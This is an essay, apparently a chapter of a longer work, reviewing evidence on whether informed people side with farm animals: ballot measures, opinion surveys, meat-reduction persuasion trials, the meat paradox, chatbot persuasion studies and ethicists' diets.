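California's Proposition 2, in November 2008, asked voters to require farmers to give pregnant pigs, veal calves and laying hens enough room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around. The official voter guide printed arguments from both sides. Supporters argued that the measure would reduce cruelty, make food safer and water cleaner, and help family farmers. Opponents warned of bird flu, more expensive eggs and $615 million in lost economic activity. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 2, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2008)* lists two polls, which found 63 per cent in favour and 24 against in July, and 60 to 27 in late October. In November, 63.4 per cent voted yes. Support hardly moved in four months of campaigning, and most of the undecided seem to have voted no.

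Ten years later, Proposition 12 set fixed minimum floor areas and required cage-free housing for hens from 2022. It also banned the sale in California of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less space, wherever the farm was. It passed with 62.7 per cent of the vote, after Californians had lived under the 2008 rules for almost four years. Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist who argued against such laws, had estimated that the 2008 rules raised egg prices in the state by at least 22 per cent, or about 75 cents a dozen. A second majority of nearly the same size is some of the best evidence that voters will accept a modest cost for the sake of hens, though many shoppers may not have known why egg prices had risen.

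The votes against Proposition 12 are harder to interpret, because some of the 37 per cent who voted no may have wanted stronger protections for the animals. According to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)*, egg and pork producers objected but formed no campaign committee. The only funded opposition came from the Humane Farming Association, an animal protection group that considered one square foot per hen a betrayal. The animal rights organisation PETA also opposed the measure.

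Massachusetts voted in 2016 on Question 3, which likewise prohibited tight confinement and the sale of food produced that way. According to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 3, Minimum Size Requirements for Farm Animal Containment (2016)*, six polls that autumn put support between 61 and 75 per cent, and 77.6 per cent voted yes. Opponents called the measure a tax on the poor. The Boston Globe, which endorsed it, put the cost at perhaps $10 per resident per year. Opponents also complained that the banned practices hardly existed in Massachusetts, which means most of the farmers who had to change lived elsewhere. Voters in the state had rejected an earlier question on the treatment of farm animals in 1988.

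### Factory farms and slaughterhouses

The Swiss initiative of September 2022 went much further. It would have banned factory farming and required every farm to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the Swiss organic farming federation, after a transition of up to 25 years. Imported animal products would have had to meet them too. In its summary of the proposal, *Factory Farming Initiative*, the Swiss government warned of higher food prices and a breach of trade agreements.

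Support fell as the vote approached. A poll for the public broadcaster SRG, gfs.bern's *1st SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (2022), found that the initiative would have passed on 8 August. Schena's *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (2022) found that by 4 September a narrow majority would have rejected it. In the referendum, 62.9 per cent voted no. The dairy producers' press release of 10 August, Swissmilk's *Tierhaltungsinitiative* (2022), warned that the vote was far from won and urged every branch of farming to make its case at once. Part of that case was that Swiss farmers already looked after their animals well.

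Many voters seem to have agreed. gfs.bern surveyed 3,112 eligible voters for its study of the vote and summarized the result on this initiative under the heading that existing Swiss law protects farm animals well enough. This is a belief about S, the amount of suffering in the formula from the previous section, and a person can hold it while giving that suffering a heavy weight. So the Swiss result is weak evidence that voters are indifferent to animals. It is also weak evidence that they reached a considered verdict on the whole proposal, since the strictness of Swiss law does not affect how farmers abroad treat the animals whose meat Switzerland imports.

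Denver's Ordinance 309 would have banned slaughterhouses in the city from 2026, closing its only one, a lamb plant with 160 workers. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports a Colorado State University estimate that the closure could remove 15 to 20 per cent of American lamb slaughter capacity and, in the worst case, affect more than 2,700 workers. Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* gives an unofficial count of 64.3 per cent against. The votes may not reflect how much people cared about lambs. The plant stands in a poor neighbourhood with a lot of pollution, which was a separate reason to vote yes. A county commissioner also predicted that producers would send their animals to slaughterhouses in other states or stop producing, which gave even people who cared about lambs a reason to vote no.

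Sonoma County voted on the same day on Measure J, which would have prohibited large confined animal farms and closed existing ones within three years. Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)* records that it got 15 per cent of the vote. The measure could have affected between 11 and 21 farms, according to Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat*, and both sides expected its passage to start a wider movement.

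### Why three passed and three failed

Proposition 2 belongs at Level 2 because it gave the animals room and left the farms in business. Proposition 12 and Question 3 also banned the sale of food from the worst systems, at a small cost to buyers, which puts them at the bottom of Level 3. The Swiss, Denver and Sonoma proposals were well within Level 3 because they would have ended a kind of production or forced farms to rebuild at great expense. None of the six proposed equal consideration for animals or a right not to be used.

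The six votes fit the idea that confinement reforms pass while measures that would end production or make it much more expensive fail. But six votes are few, and others fit the pattern less well. Massachusetts voters chose in 2008 to close the state's two greyhound tracks, after narrowly rejecting a similar question in 2000. That ended an industry, though one that few people would miss. In Denver, a ban on fur sales was losing 58 to 42 in the count the day after the 2024 election, even though it would have made little difference to most voters' lives.

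In 2022, 48 per cent of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city, a larger share than in Denver. The group behind the ban reportedly had no objection to slaughterhouses outside the city limits, so the result may have had little to do with animals.

Campaign money may explain the results instead, since the better-funded side appears to have won all six votes. Supporters raised about nineteen times as much as the opposing committee for Proposition 12 and ten times as much for Question 3. In *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland*, Peter published the Swiss campaigners' own assessment, which blamed the defeat partly on an opposition with far greater resources and partly on a proposal with too many demands. In Denver, the ban's supporters claimed in a press release, PRWeb's *Denver voters to decide fate of city's last slaughterhouse* (2024),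 that opponents were spending nearly $2 million.

Spending was most even on Proposition 2, with $10.43 million for it and $8.82 million against, and it won easily. That suggests an expensive No campaign cannot by itself defeat a moderate reform. But the No side spent only about 24 cents per Californian, while opponents of Measure J raised more than $1.7 million in a county of half a million people, or over $3 per resident. The two explanations are also connected, because an industry spends more when a proposal threatens to close it. Egg and pork producers who disliked Proposition 12 did not think it worth forming a committee to oppose it.

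### Surveys on banning slaughterhouses

Opinion surveys suggest much more support for bans than the 15 per cent in Sonoma. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked 1,094 American adults whether they agreed with short statements such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Among those with an opinion, 47 per cent supported that ban and 49 per cent supported a ban on factory farming. Among all respondents, the figures were 43 and 42 per cent respectively. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis 2021) again reported strong support for the slaughterhouse ban in 2020.

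These answers are odd in a country where only about one person in a hundred seems to be vegetarian. In the 2017 survey, 97 per cent also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them otherwise. F. Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, of Oklahoma State University, thought the results outrageous, but when they repeated the slaughterhouse question in 2018 they also found 47 per cent support. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed, and that they could not eat meat without them. More than a quarter said no, and excluding them reduced support to 34 per cent.

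Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports a stricter test from 2022. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to ban slaughterhouses, "where farmed animals are killed to then be sold as meat". They then read supporters' argument that killing animals is wrong and that no way of killing them for meat is humane, and opponents' argument that people have a right to eat meat, that present practices are humane and affordable, and that the law can prevent cruelty without a ban. In an experiment with 700 people, half also had to explain their answer. Support, weighted to represent the population, was 7.9 per cent among those who had to explain their answer and 20.4 per cent among the rest. A larger survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answer, found 15.7 per cent in support and 67.7 per cent opposed.

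Most of the drop from over 40 per cent therefore came before anybody had to give reasons. The effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. Without weighting, support for the ban was 16.5 and 11.5 per cent in the two halves of the experiment, and the margins of error overlap. The earlier part of the drop could come from the definition, the opposing argument, the mention of Congress, the different answer options or the different pool of respondents, because the retest changed them all at once.

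The retest shows that agreement with a one-line statement is a poor guide to support for a real ban, but it is much weaker evidence about what people think of animals after reflection. Each person answered only once, so the retest did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and a minute with two short paragraphs allows little reflection. The case for the ban used a Level 4 argument, that killing animals is wrong, and did not mention what happens inside a slaughterhouse. People who rejected it may still have cared a good deal about suffering. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the result may depend on the arguments it chose and recommends also testing milder proposals and messages.

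Social Change Lab's more recent survey, *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*, reports that 56 per cent of British and 45 per cent of American respondents supported a ban on factory farming, and that people who knew more about common practices opposed them more strongly. This could be because information moves people towards animals, or because people who already dislike factory farming read more about it.

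### An open consultation

In late 2025 the European Commission invited anyone to comment on its plans to revise EU animal welfare law, and received more than 190,000 responses from 159 countries. According to *EU* (2026), a report on the pig-industry news site 3tres3, 99 per cent of the citizens who responded thought it important or very important to move towards cage-free farming, compared with about 46 per cent of companies and associations.

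The 99 per cent came from people who heard about the consultation and cared enough to fill it in. Even if every response had come from inside the EU, fewer than one resident in two thousand would have taken part, and a large share of responses came from Germany. Massachusetts voters approved a similar measure by 78 per cent, the most favourable of the six ballot results. The number of responses does not correct for self-selection, because another 190,000 people recruited through the same networks would probably have given the same answer. A random sample of a thousand would be a better guide to public opinion. Although responses came from 159 countries, the consultation was not a survey of world opinion. The ballots took place in the United States and Switzerland, so they don't show how voters in poorer countries would weigh the price of eggs against the comfort of hens.

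### Whether a campaign is deliberation

A referendum at least partly avoids the recruitment problem of mini-publics. Farmers and keen meat-eaters who would decline to spend a weekend discussing animal welfare do vote when a proposal to close farms is on the ballot. Voters hear both sides, and their decision has consequences.

The arguments get a much worse hearing than in a mini-public, though. Nobody checks that the two sides get equal time or that their claims are true. In the Proposition 2 voter guide, opponents claimed that the measure would in effect ban cage-free eggs and force hens outdoors for most of the day. In Massachusetts, the printed case against Question 3 (reproduced in an Animal Law Conference document, 2018) began with consumers' right to choose what they buy. The Denver opponents campaigned as "Stop the Ban, Protect Jobs" and, according to Investigate Midwest's *Denver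 voters reject meatpacking plant ban* (2024), celebrated the ordinance's defeat by calling it a "baaaaaaaad idea". In Sonoma, ABC News' *Voters in Northern California county to vote* described huge numbers of signs against Measure J along roads and in front yards. The measure's backers later accused their opponents of scaring voters with lies, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Sonoma County CAFO ban measure fails* (2024).

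Voters also don't have to listen to the campaign or give reasons for their vote, so the results don't show whether they were concerned about hens or afraid of salmonella. A Swiss citizens' assembly on food policy, held the same year as the referendum, came closer to informed deliberation than the campaign did.

The campaigns are still useful for testing the claim that informed people would side with animals, because being informed includes knowing what that would cost. In California and Massachusetts, support for roomier housing survived months of warnings about the price of eggs. In Switzerland, support for ending factory farming fell from a majority to 37 per cent in under seven weeks, while opponents pressed arguments about cost and existing law. Some of those who changed sides may have learned something, and others may have seized on a reason to leave things as they were. Persuasion experiments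 can examine the second reaction more closely than elections can.

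## Persuasion experiments and why people resist them, 2010–2026

In a persuasion experiment, researchers show some people a film, a leaflet or an argument, show others something unrelated, and compare the two groups afterwards. They assign people at random, so a difference between the groups should come from the material and not from who chose to attend, as it could with the juries. Most persuasion experiments about animals try to get people to eat less meat. They usually present one side, with no reply from a farmer, so they test information and argument with little or no discussion.

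### Attitude, intention and consumption

Researchers measure three kinds of outcome. Attitudes are what people think, for example that factory farming is cruel. Intentions are what people say they will do, such as eat less meat next week. Consumption is what they then eat.

Effects tend to shrink from attitudes to intentions to behavior. Agreeing that hens suffer takes no effort and planning to eat fewer eggs takes very little, but carrying out the plan means giving something up at meal after meal. People also forget or slip back into habit. Some guess what the researchers hope to hear and say it, which psychologists call social desirability bias, and this is easier to do when answering a question about next week than when a cafeteria receipt records the purchase. Someone who skips meat at lunch may also eat more of it at dinner, so a trial that records a single meal can show a reduction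 when total consumption hasn't fallen.

Consumption is the hardest outcome to fake, but it measures moral views only indirectly. A Californian could vote to get hens out of cages and keep buying eggs, because a law affects millions more hens than her breakfast does. Eating less meat for the animals' sake suggests something like Level 3, since the eater gives something up, but failing to eat less does not rule Level 3 out.

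For a long time researchers relied on easier measures, such as what people said they would eat. In *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, Bianchi, Dorsel and colleagues (2018) found only two studies that gave people written information about animal welfare. Readers in both said they would eat less meat, but neither study measured whether they did.

### The "Good For Us" trials

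*Good For Us*, a 20-minute film by the animal protection charity The Humane League, argues for plant-based diets on grounds of health, the environment and animal welfare. It shows hens in filthy battery cages and cuts from a shed of live chickens to packaged chicken in a supermarket. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized trials of the film. Peacock worked for the charity's research arm, so the team had no obvious interest in finding that the film failed.

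For the first trial, the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, using a vague description that did not mention meat. They assigned 327 people to watch the film and 322 to watch a motivational talk of the same length about shame and vulnerability. An average of twelve days later, they invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated survey about what they had eaten in the past week. It included questions about sweetened drinks and refined grains to hide its purpose. Only 3 per cent of the film's viewers seemed to know what the study was for.

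The 574 people who came back had eaten much the same whichever video they saw. The film group ate an estimated 0.33 ounces (about 9 grams) less meat, fish, eggs and dairy a week, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.1 ounces less to 5.5 ounces more. Inattention does not explain this, because 95 per cent of viewers correctly recalled that the film had covered the suffering of farm animals. Twelve days after the viewing, Mathur and colleagues also found no detectable change in how people valued animals morally or in how important they thought animal welfare was. This matters more for the claim about reflection than the diet result does, because viewers had taken in the film's main fact about animals.

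The second trial deliberately copied the weaker design of earlier research. Three hundred people from the same website watched one of the two videos and answered questions immediately. Of the film viewers, 68 per cent said they would eat less meat and other animal products over the next week, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. The researchers also asked about the previous week, which the film could not have affected. Film viewers reported eating about 4 ounces less than the control group. That gap could easily be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if some viewers were understating what they ate.

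These were different people from those in the first trial, so the two results do not show anyone breaking a resolution. The third trial comes closer. Mathur and colleagues invited people from a Stanford register of volunteers for nutrition research and, after the film, asked them to pledge to cut down, set a date and choose a strategy, then sent a reminder a week later. Sixty per cent of the film group made at least one pledge. Two weeks after the film, the group's estimated consumption was 2.5 ounces a week below that of the controls, with a confidence interval from 8.8 ounces less to 3.9 more. Only 217 of the 665 participants answered the last survey, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

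In the first trial, however, the researchers estimated a reduction of 8.8 ounces a week among viewers who passed a strict attention check. This is hard to reconcile with the overall difference of 0.33 ounces. The method scales up that difference to allow for people who did not pay attention. Since 76 per cent of the film group and 9 per cent of the controls passed the check, the result should be about half an ounce.

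### Pooling the trials

Earlier the same year the team had published a more hopeful review, *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021). It pooled 100 studies and found that people who saw such an appeal were about 22 per cent more likely than a control group to eat less meat or intend to. Much of this evidence concerned intentions, and the second *Good For Us* trial showed that a film can shift intentions a great deal without any sign of a change in diet.

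Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, applied stricter rules. They accepted only randomized trials that measured consumption at least a day after the treatment began and had at least 25 people in each group, or ten clusters such as school classes. Forty-one studies qualified, with 112 interventions and about 87,000 participants. The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.07, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.12.

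A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. At 0.07, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the message would have eaten less about 52 times in 100. In the first *Good For Us* trial, the standard deviation was roughly 36 ounces a week, so an effect of 0.07 would be about 2.5 ounces (70 grams) a week, including milk and eggs. That is less than a small hamburger. The trial's confidence interval easily includes a reduction of that size, so its null result does not conflict with the pooled estimate.

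Crude measurement may partly explain why the standardized effect is small. Random errors in people's reports widen the spread of answers without changing the average difference, which makes the standardized effect smaller. For meat and eggs, answers on this type of questionnaire correlate at only about 0.5 with more careful day-by-day recalls. If that held across the trials, the true standardized effect would be about 0.14, which is still small. The estimate in ounces would stay the same.

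When Green and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the estimate fell to 0.01, with an interval that included zero. When they instead added 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards, it rose to 0.2, so the weaker studies tended to find larger effects. Average effects fell from 0.16 in the 2000s to 0.05 in the 2020s.

Appeals to animal welfare had an effect of 0.03, or about an ounce a week in the terms used above, compared with 0.08 for health appeals and 0.09 for environmental ones. Green and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as causal, because the studies differed in other ways and many messages mixed several arguments. Campaigns that targeted only red and processed meat had a larger effect on consumption of that meat, at 0.25. But people who give up beef may eat more chicken, which can mean more animals on farms because a cow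 yields far more meat than a chicken.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the review. In *Can we do useful meta-analysis?* (2025), David Reinstein called the review ambitious and useful but thought it had important limitations. Pooling leaflets, lectures and menu changes into one average can hide the effect of an unusually good film, and several individual studies reported effects much larger than the average.

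### Films, leaflets and pledges that seemed to work

The best recent candidate is a trial by Lisa Kramer and Peter Landry of the University of Toronto. They showed business-school students either 16 minutes on pig farming from the Australian documentary *Dominion* or a film about forest fungi. 1,149 students chose a meal from a local café's menu before the film, right after it and a week later, according to *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. Each student had a 50% chance of receiving a voucher for a meal they had picked, which gave them a reason to choose what they really wanted.

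In the *Dominion* group, 90.1 per cent chose meat at the start and 77.9 per cent a week later, according to Farm Transparency Project's *Meat consumption is rising. Could this animal cruelty video slow it down?*, a repost of a Vox article. The control group showed no significant shift. The 12-point drop after a week is large for this field, though it was about half the drop straight after the film.

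The contrast with *Good For Us* could come from the film or from the measure. *Dominion* was harsher and dealt with one animal. But Kramer and Landry also asked the same students the same question three times, which made the study's purpose easy to guess, and a free café meal is a much smaller test than a week of eating. In a Stanford University seminar abstract, the researchers suggest that both the film and the measure may have contributed. Showing *Dominion* with a disguised follow-up like Mathur's would settle much of the question.

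Some other positive results come from small samples. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, gave café vouchers to people in Edinburgh who had watched a film on either the environmental costs of livestock or renewable energy. Sixteen of the 22 people in the livestock group bought a meatless meal, compared with five of 17 in the other group. If two of those sixteen had bought meat, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. At Cambridge they added a film on the ethics of eating animals. About a fifth of the people who saw one of the two livestock films chose the plant-based option at a formal dinner, and nobody in the control group did, but neither film had a significant effect on its own.

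The effects mostly faded when researchers followed people for longer. In *Changing Hearts and Plates* (2021), Haile, Jalil and colleagues gave American students either a pamphlet asking them to give up meat for the animals' sake or one that did not mention diet, then tracked over 200,000 purchases in the college's dining halls. They found no lasting overall effect, and small reductions in some groups disappeared within about two months. In a French trial described in *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge* (2025), students who pledged to eat less meat did so during the month. Three months later, they and the control group were both eating less meat than at the start, by the same amount.

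### How people keep eating meat and caring about animals

Most meat-eaters say they care about animals. Psychologists call this the meat paradox and have studied several ways people cope with it.

One way people resist is to think less of the animal. In an experiment published in 2010 by Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian, participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status, though the snack had given them no new information about cows. Eating beef also indirectly lowered their estimate of a cow's capacity to suffer. In later work, Bastian and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to a cow or sheep when they expected to eat meat soon.

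Another response is to justify eating meat. Jared Piazza and colleagues (2015) asked people why it is all right to eat meat, and between 83 and 91 per cent of the reasons they gave were that meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. People who endorsed these reasons more strongly also included fewer animals in their circle of moral concern. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the reasons reduce people's concern or only express a lack of it. A chatbot experiment, described below, tested how firmly people hold each of the four reasons.

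People can also choose not to learn how farms treat animals. Marleen Onwezen and Cor van der Weele argued in 2016, from survey evidence, that some consumers who look indifferent are ambivalent and ignore information to avoid discomfort. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017) gave people a choice between a picture of how farms house pregnant sows and a blank screen, and about a third picked the blank screen. This choice suggests that they expected the picture to trouble them, but it does not prove that they doubted their own conduct, since many people who approve of surgery would rather not watch an operation.

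If people manage to eat meat partly by not connecting the dish with the animal, reminding them should change what they order. Truthdig's *See the Pig, Order the Falafel* reports a trial in a British university cafeteria where some menus showed a picture of the living animal beside each meat dish. The odds of a customer choosing a vegetarian dish were 22 per cent higher with the pictures. If 30 per cent would have chosen one without the pictures, about 34 per cent would with them. Customers learned nothing new from the pictures, since they already knew that pork comes from pigs.

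Finally, people resist being told what to do, a response psychologists call reactance. *The Rage Against Meat Reduction*, from the advocacy newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), describes an experiment with 1,070 British meat-eaters. A message asking them to reflect on the gap between their concern for the environment and their diet increased reactance. A message offering simple steps, such as eating more lentils, also increased reactance and made people less willing to change. Blunt criticism seems to do no better. *Online meat-shaming may do little to change minds, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people became defensive when a stranger said they ate meat because they didn't care about the planet, and more so when the message was private. These messages concerned the environment, but a moral appeal on behalf of pigs could easily meet the same response.

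### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike someone watching a film, a person talking with an AI system can raise objections and get answers, but she does not deliberate with fellow citizens as a juror does. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people talk briefly with ChatGPT-4o about eating meat. Afterwards they were less committed to eating it and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural, but their belief that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

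The chatbot seems to have changed the beliefs that factual information can correct, much as the juries' experts did. Whether people need meat to be healthy is a factual question, and a well-informed conversation partner can correct a mistaken answer. But eating meat is in fact normal in most countries, and arguments don't change how meat tastes.

However, the study is weak evidence of lasting change. Karakaş and Jaeger call it a proof of concept. Like the online study of pig housing, it compared people's answers before and after, so some of the change may come from answering twice. It also measured what people said, not what they ate, and *Good For Us* found a large immediate effect on intentions but no change in consumption.

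On other topics, some effects of AI dialogue do last. *Durable attitude change using active processing* reports conversations in which a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about legal kidney markets and free trade. Most changes were still present after a week. At seven weeks, only the conversations that used stories still had an effect, though the change across all conversations combined was detectable at eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If that holds for meat, a lasting change of view would not show that people remembered the reasons for it.

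Researchers have also begun to simulate entire persuasive conversations, with AI systems playing the meat-eater, as in *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025). Simulations may help researchers design better conversations, but they cannot show whether real people would eat differently. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to talk about meat or another subject, then ask them weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, about their views of animals and what they had eaten.

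### How meat becomes a moral matter

People do not always resist persuasion. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2019) followed people over time to see how they come to view a habit as a moral issue rather than a matter of taste. One of their three studies tracked students on a university course. In the other two, participants watched a short series of videos about why eating meat should count as a moral question, and answered the same questions at several points.

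Feinberg and colleagues found that some but not all people came to see meat as a moral issue, mainly in two ways. One was through moral emotions such as guilt and disgust. The other was moral piggybacking, their term for connecting a new issue with a principle one already holds. For example, someone who believes that causing needless suffering is wrong comes to see a pig farm as a case of it.

Piggybacking is close to what Singer expected reasoning to do, while the emotional route is closer to Haidt's view. Piggybacking also complicates Garner's distinction between facts and values. A person who applies an old principle to pigs for the first time changes her moral view of pigs without adopting a new principle, and she may now give their suffering more weight. If so, w in the formula B > w × S has risen for pigs, although her general beliefs about suffering are the same. Because the studies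 had no comparison group that took an unrelated course, they are better evidence of who changes than of how many people a given message will change.

### A considered view or a failure to reflect

How much the null results count against the claim about informed deliberation depends on whether resistance to these messages reflects a considered view.

Some philosophers think a person can reflect carefully and still eat meat. Loren Lomasky argued in 2013 that meat contributes so much to human lives that eating it is justified. Viewers of *Good For Us* may have reached a similar judgement less explicitly, understanding that animals suffer but deciding that their own meals matter more. If so, the film's failure is evidence that information does not move people to Level 3.

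Bastian and Loughnan argued in a 2017 paper on the meat paradox that people want meat but dislike harming animals, so they adjust their beliefs until the two no longer seem to conflict. On this view, a 20-minute film that fails to change anyone's diet shows only that these defences are strong. It is little evidence of what the same people would want if they reasoned well.

The beef and nuts experiment supports Bastian and Loughnan. In a considered judgement, S depends on evidence about the animal and w on moral principle, while a person's enjoyment of meat belongs in B. When eating beef lowers the moral status people give a cow, the benefit has affected the other side of the formula. By almost any standard that is a reasoning error, because eating beef gives people no new evidence about cows. Advocates can fairly discount ratings of animals' minds from people who have a stake in rating them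 low.

This argument explains only part of the resistance. The experiment shows that eating meat lowers concern somewhat, but not that concern would be high without it. Calling meat "nice" is not a mistake in reasoning either. If someone says that she enjoys meat (her B) and gives animals' interests little weight (her w), showing that she is wrong takes a moral argument, not a correction of bias. People who bristle at a stranger's reproach may be reacting to the stranger rather than expressing a view about animals.

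The same scrutiny applies to people who change their minds. In the *Dominion* trial, students who felt ashamed were more likely to switch to meatless meals. Their shame may be a fitting response to what they learned about pig farms, or it may be the short-lived effect of an upsetting film. If advocates dismiss every refusal as defensiveness but accept every change of mind as insight, no result could count against the claim that informed people side with animals. Advocates need a test of bias that does not depend on which answer people give.

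By that standard, the evidence on diet reveals little about reflective moral views, because habit and cost can keep people eating meat against their own judgement. The unchanged moral attitudes in the first *Good For Us* trial count against the claim more directly. Viewers had learned that farm animals suffer, nobody was asking them to give anything up when they answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers had disguised its purpose. But watching one 20-minute film that was only partly about animals falls far short of informed reflection, so the result is only weak evidence.

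A better test would vary how much people would have to give up if they cared about animals, without telling them anything new about animals. *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs* sets out a model in which news of a good substitute for meat should, if anything, increase people's moral concern about farming. A pig suffers just as much whether or not shops sell a good plant-based sausage, so if concern rises when people hear of the sausage, some of their earlier indifference came from wanting to keep eating meat. If they believe the sausage is just as good as meat and their concern doesn't change, their stated views were more likely sincere.

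## Ethicists and students who study the ethics of meat, 2014–2023

People who watched *Good For Us* thought about farm animals for twenty minutes. Philosophers who specialise in ethics may have thought about them for years, and many teach the arguments to students. If informed reflection moves people toward including animals, ethicists' beliefs should reflect that. Their students allow a better-controlled test, because a university can assign some to study the ethics of meat and others to study something else.

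### What ethicists believe and what they eat

In 2009 two American philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, sent a questionnaire to professors in the United States. About 60 per cent replied, according to a blog post, Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009). The published study, Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), compares 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors outside philosophy. They rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from 1, very morally bad, to 9, very morally good. Later they said how often they ate such meat and whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal. An earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives these results:

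| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they ate none | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Average meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call regular meat-eating bad, but only 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten meat the previous evening, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Schwitzgebel and Rust trusted the question about the previous evening's meal more because it is harder to fudge. Of the people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the previous evening, though accurate answers would put that figure at no more than one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

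The figures on people who ate no mammal meat look more reliable, since only two of the 110 who said so had eaten any the evening before. If they are accurate, the difference in mammal meat eating between ethicists and professors outside philosophy is almost entirely in how many give it up altogether. Among those who ate it at all, about 51 per cent of ethicists and about 52 per cent of the other professors had done so the evening before. Schwitzgebel noticed the same pattern across the whole sample in a post called *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat* (2010). People who never ate mammal meat were much more likely to call eating it bad, but among those who sometimes ate it, he found little or no relation between their moral view and how much they ate.

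So at least a third of the ethicists thought regular meat-eating was bad and still ate some. They may have thought it only slightly bad. The ethicists' average rating was 4.0, one point below neutral, and only twelve of the 573 respondents chose "very morally bad". None of those twelve had eaten meat the evening before. Respondents also didn't give reasons for their ratings, so a low rating could have reflected concern about the climate rather than about animals.

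It is unclear whether reflection produced these views. Philosophers in other fields differed from professors outside philosophy by 26 points, while ethicists differed from other philosophers by only 15. Training in philosophy may change people's views, or philosophy may attract people who already think this way, and a single survey is not enough to determine which.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They too found that ethicists generally behaved no better than other professors, except that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

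Philosophers remain divided over eating animals. In autumn 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, ran a larger survey asking philosophers around the world whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances. According to its *Survey Results*, 48 per cent of the 1,764 who answered accepted or leaned toward the view that eating both is permissible. Another 26 per cent leaned toward vegetarianism and 18 per cent toward veganism. Respondents could pick more than one answer, so the share who thought eating animals wrong was between 40 and 45 per cent. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, but because it covered a hundred topics, those with strong views on meat may have been no more likely than others to respond.

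Philosophers mostly agree that animals have experiences, as Level 1 requires, but they disagree about what follows. Of the 1,092 who answered a question about other minds, 89 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that some cats are conscious, and 65 per cent said the same of fish. Someone who thinks it permissible to eat meat could still want an end to factory farming, so the 48 per cent may include many people at Level 3. But close to half of philosophers do not think it wrong to eat animals, even after as much reflection as anyone is likely to give the question.

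### Rachels's argument in the classroom

Classroom research on this subject has relied heavily on a ten-page article by the American philosopher James Rachels, "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" (2004). Rachels argues that modern meat production causes animals a great deal of suffering, that our enjoyment of the taste of meat is not a good enough reason to cause so much suffering, and that it is therefore wrong to eat meat produced in this way.

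In the formula used earlier, B > w × S, Rachels claims that S is very large and that B is only a pleasure of taste, so w × S exceeds B even if w is modest. His argument does not require readers to accept that animals have rights or that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's. Someone at Level 1 can get to Level 3 with the facts about farms and a judgement about how much taste is worth. A reader can reject the argument by denying that the suffering is so great, by insisting that meat also provides health, custom and company, or by denying that her own purchases make any difference to the animals.

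In 2017 Schwitzgebel tested the article on students at the University of California, Riverside, where he teaches. He worked with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher who had compared reasoning to an escalator. All three expected the article to change students' opinions. Cokelet and Singer also expected students to buy much less meat, based on their own teaching. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in students' purchases, based on his results with ethicists.

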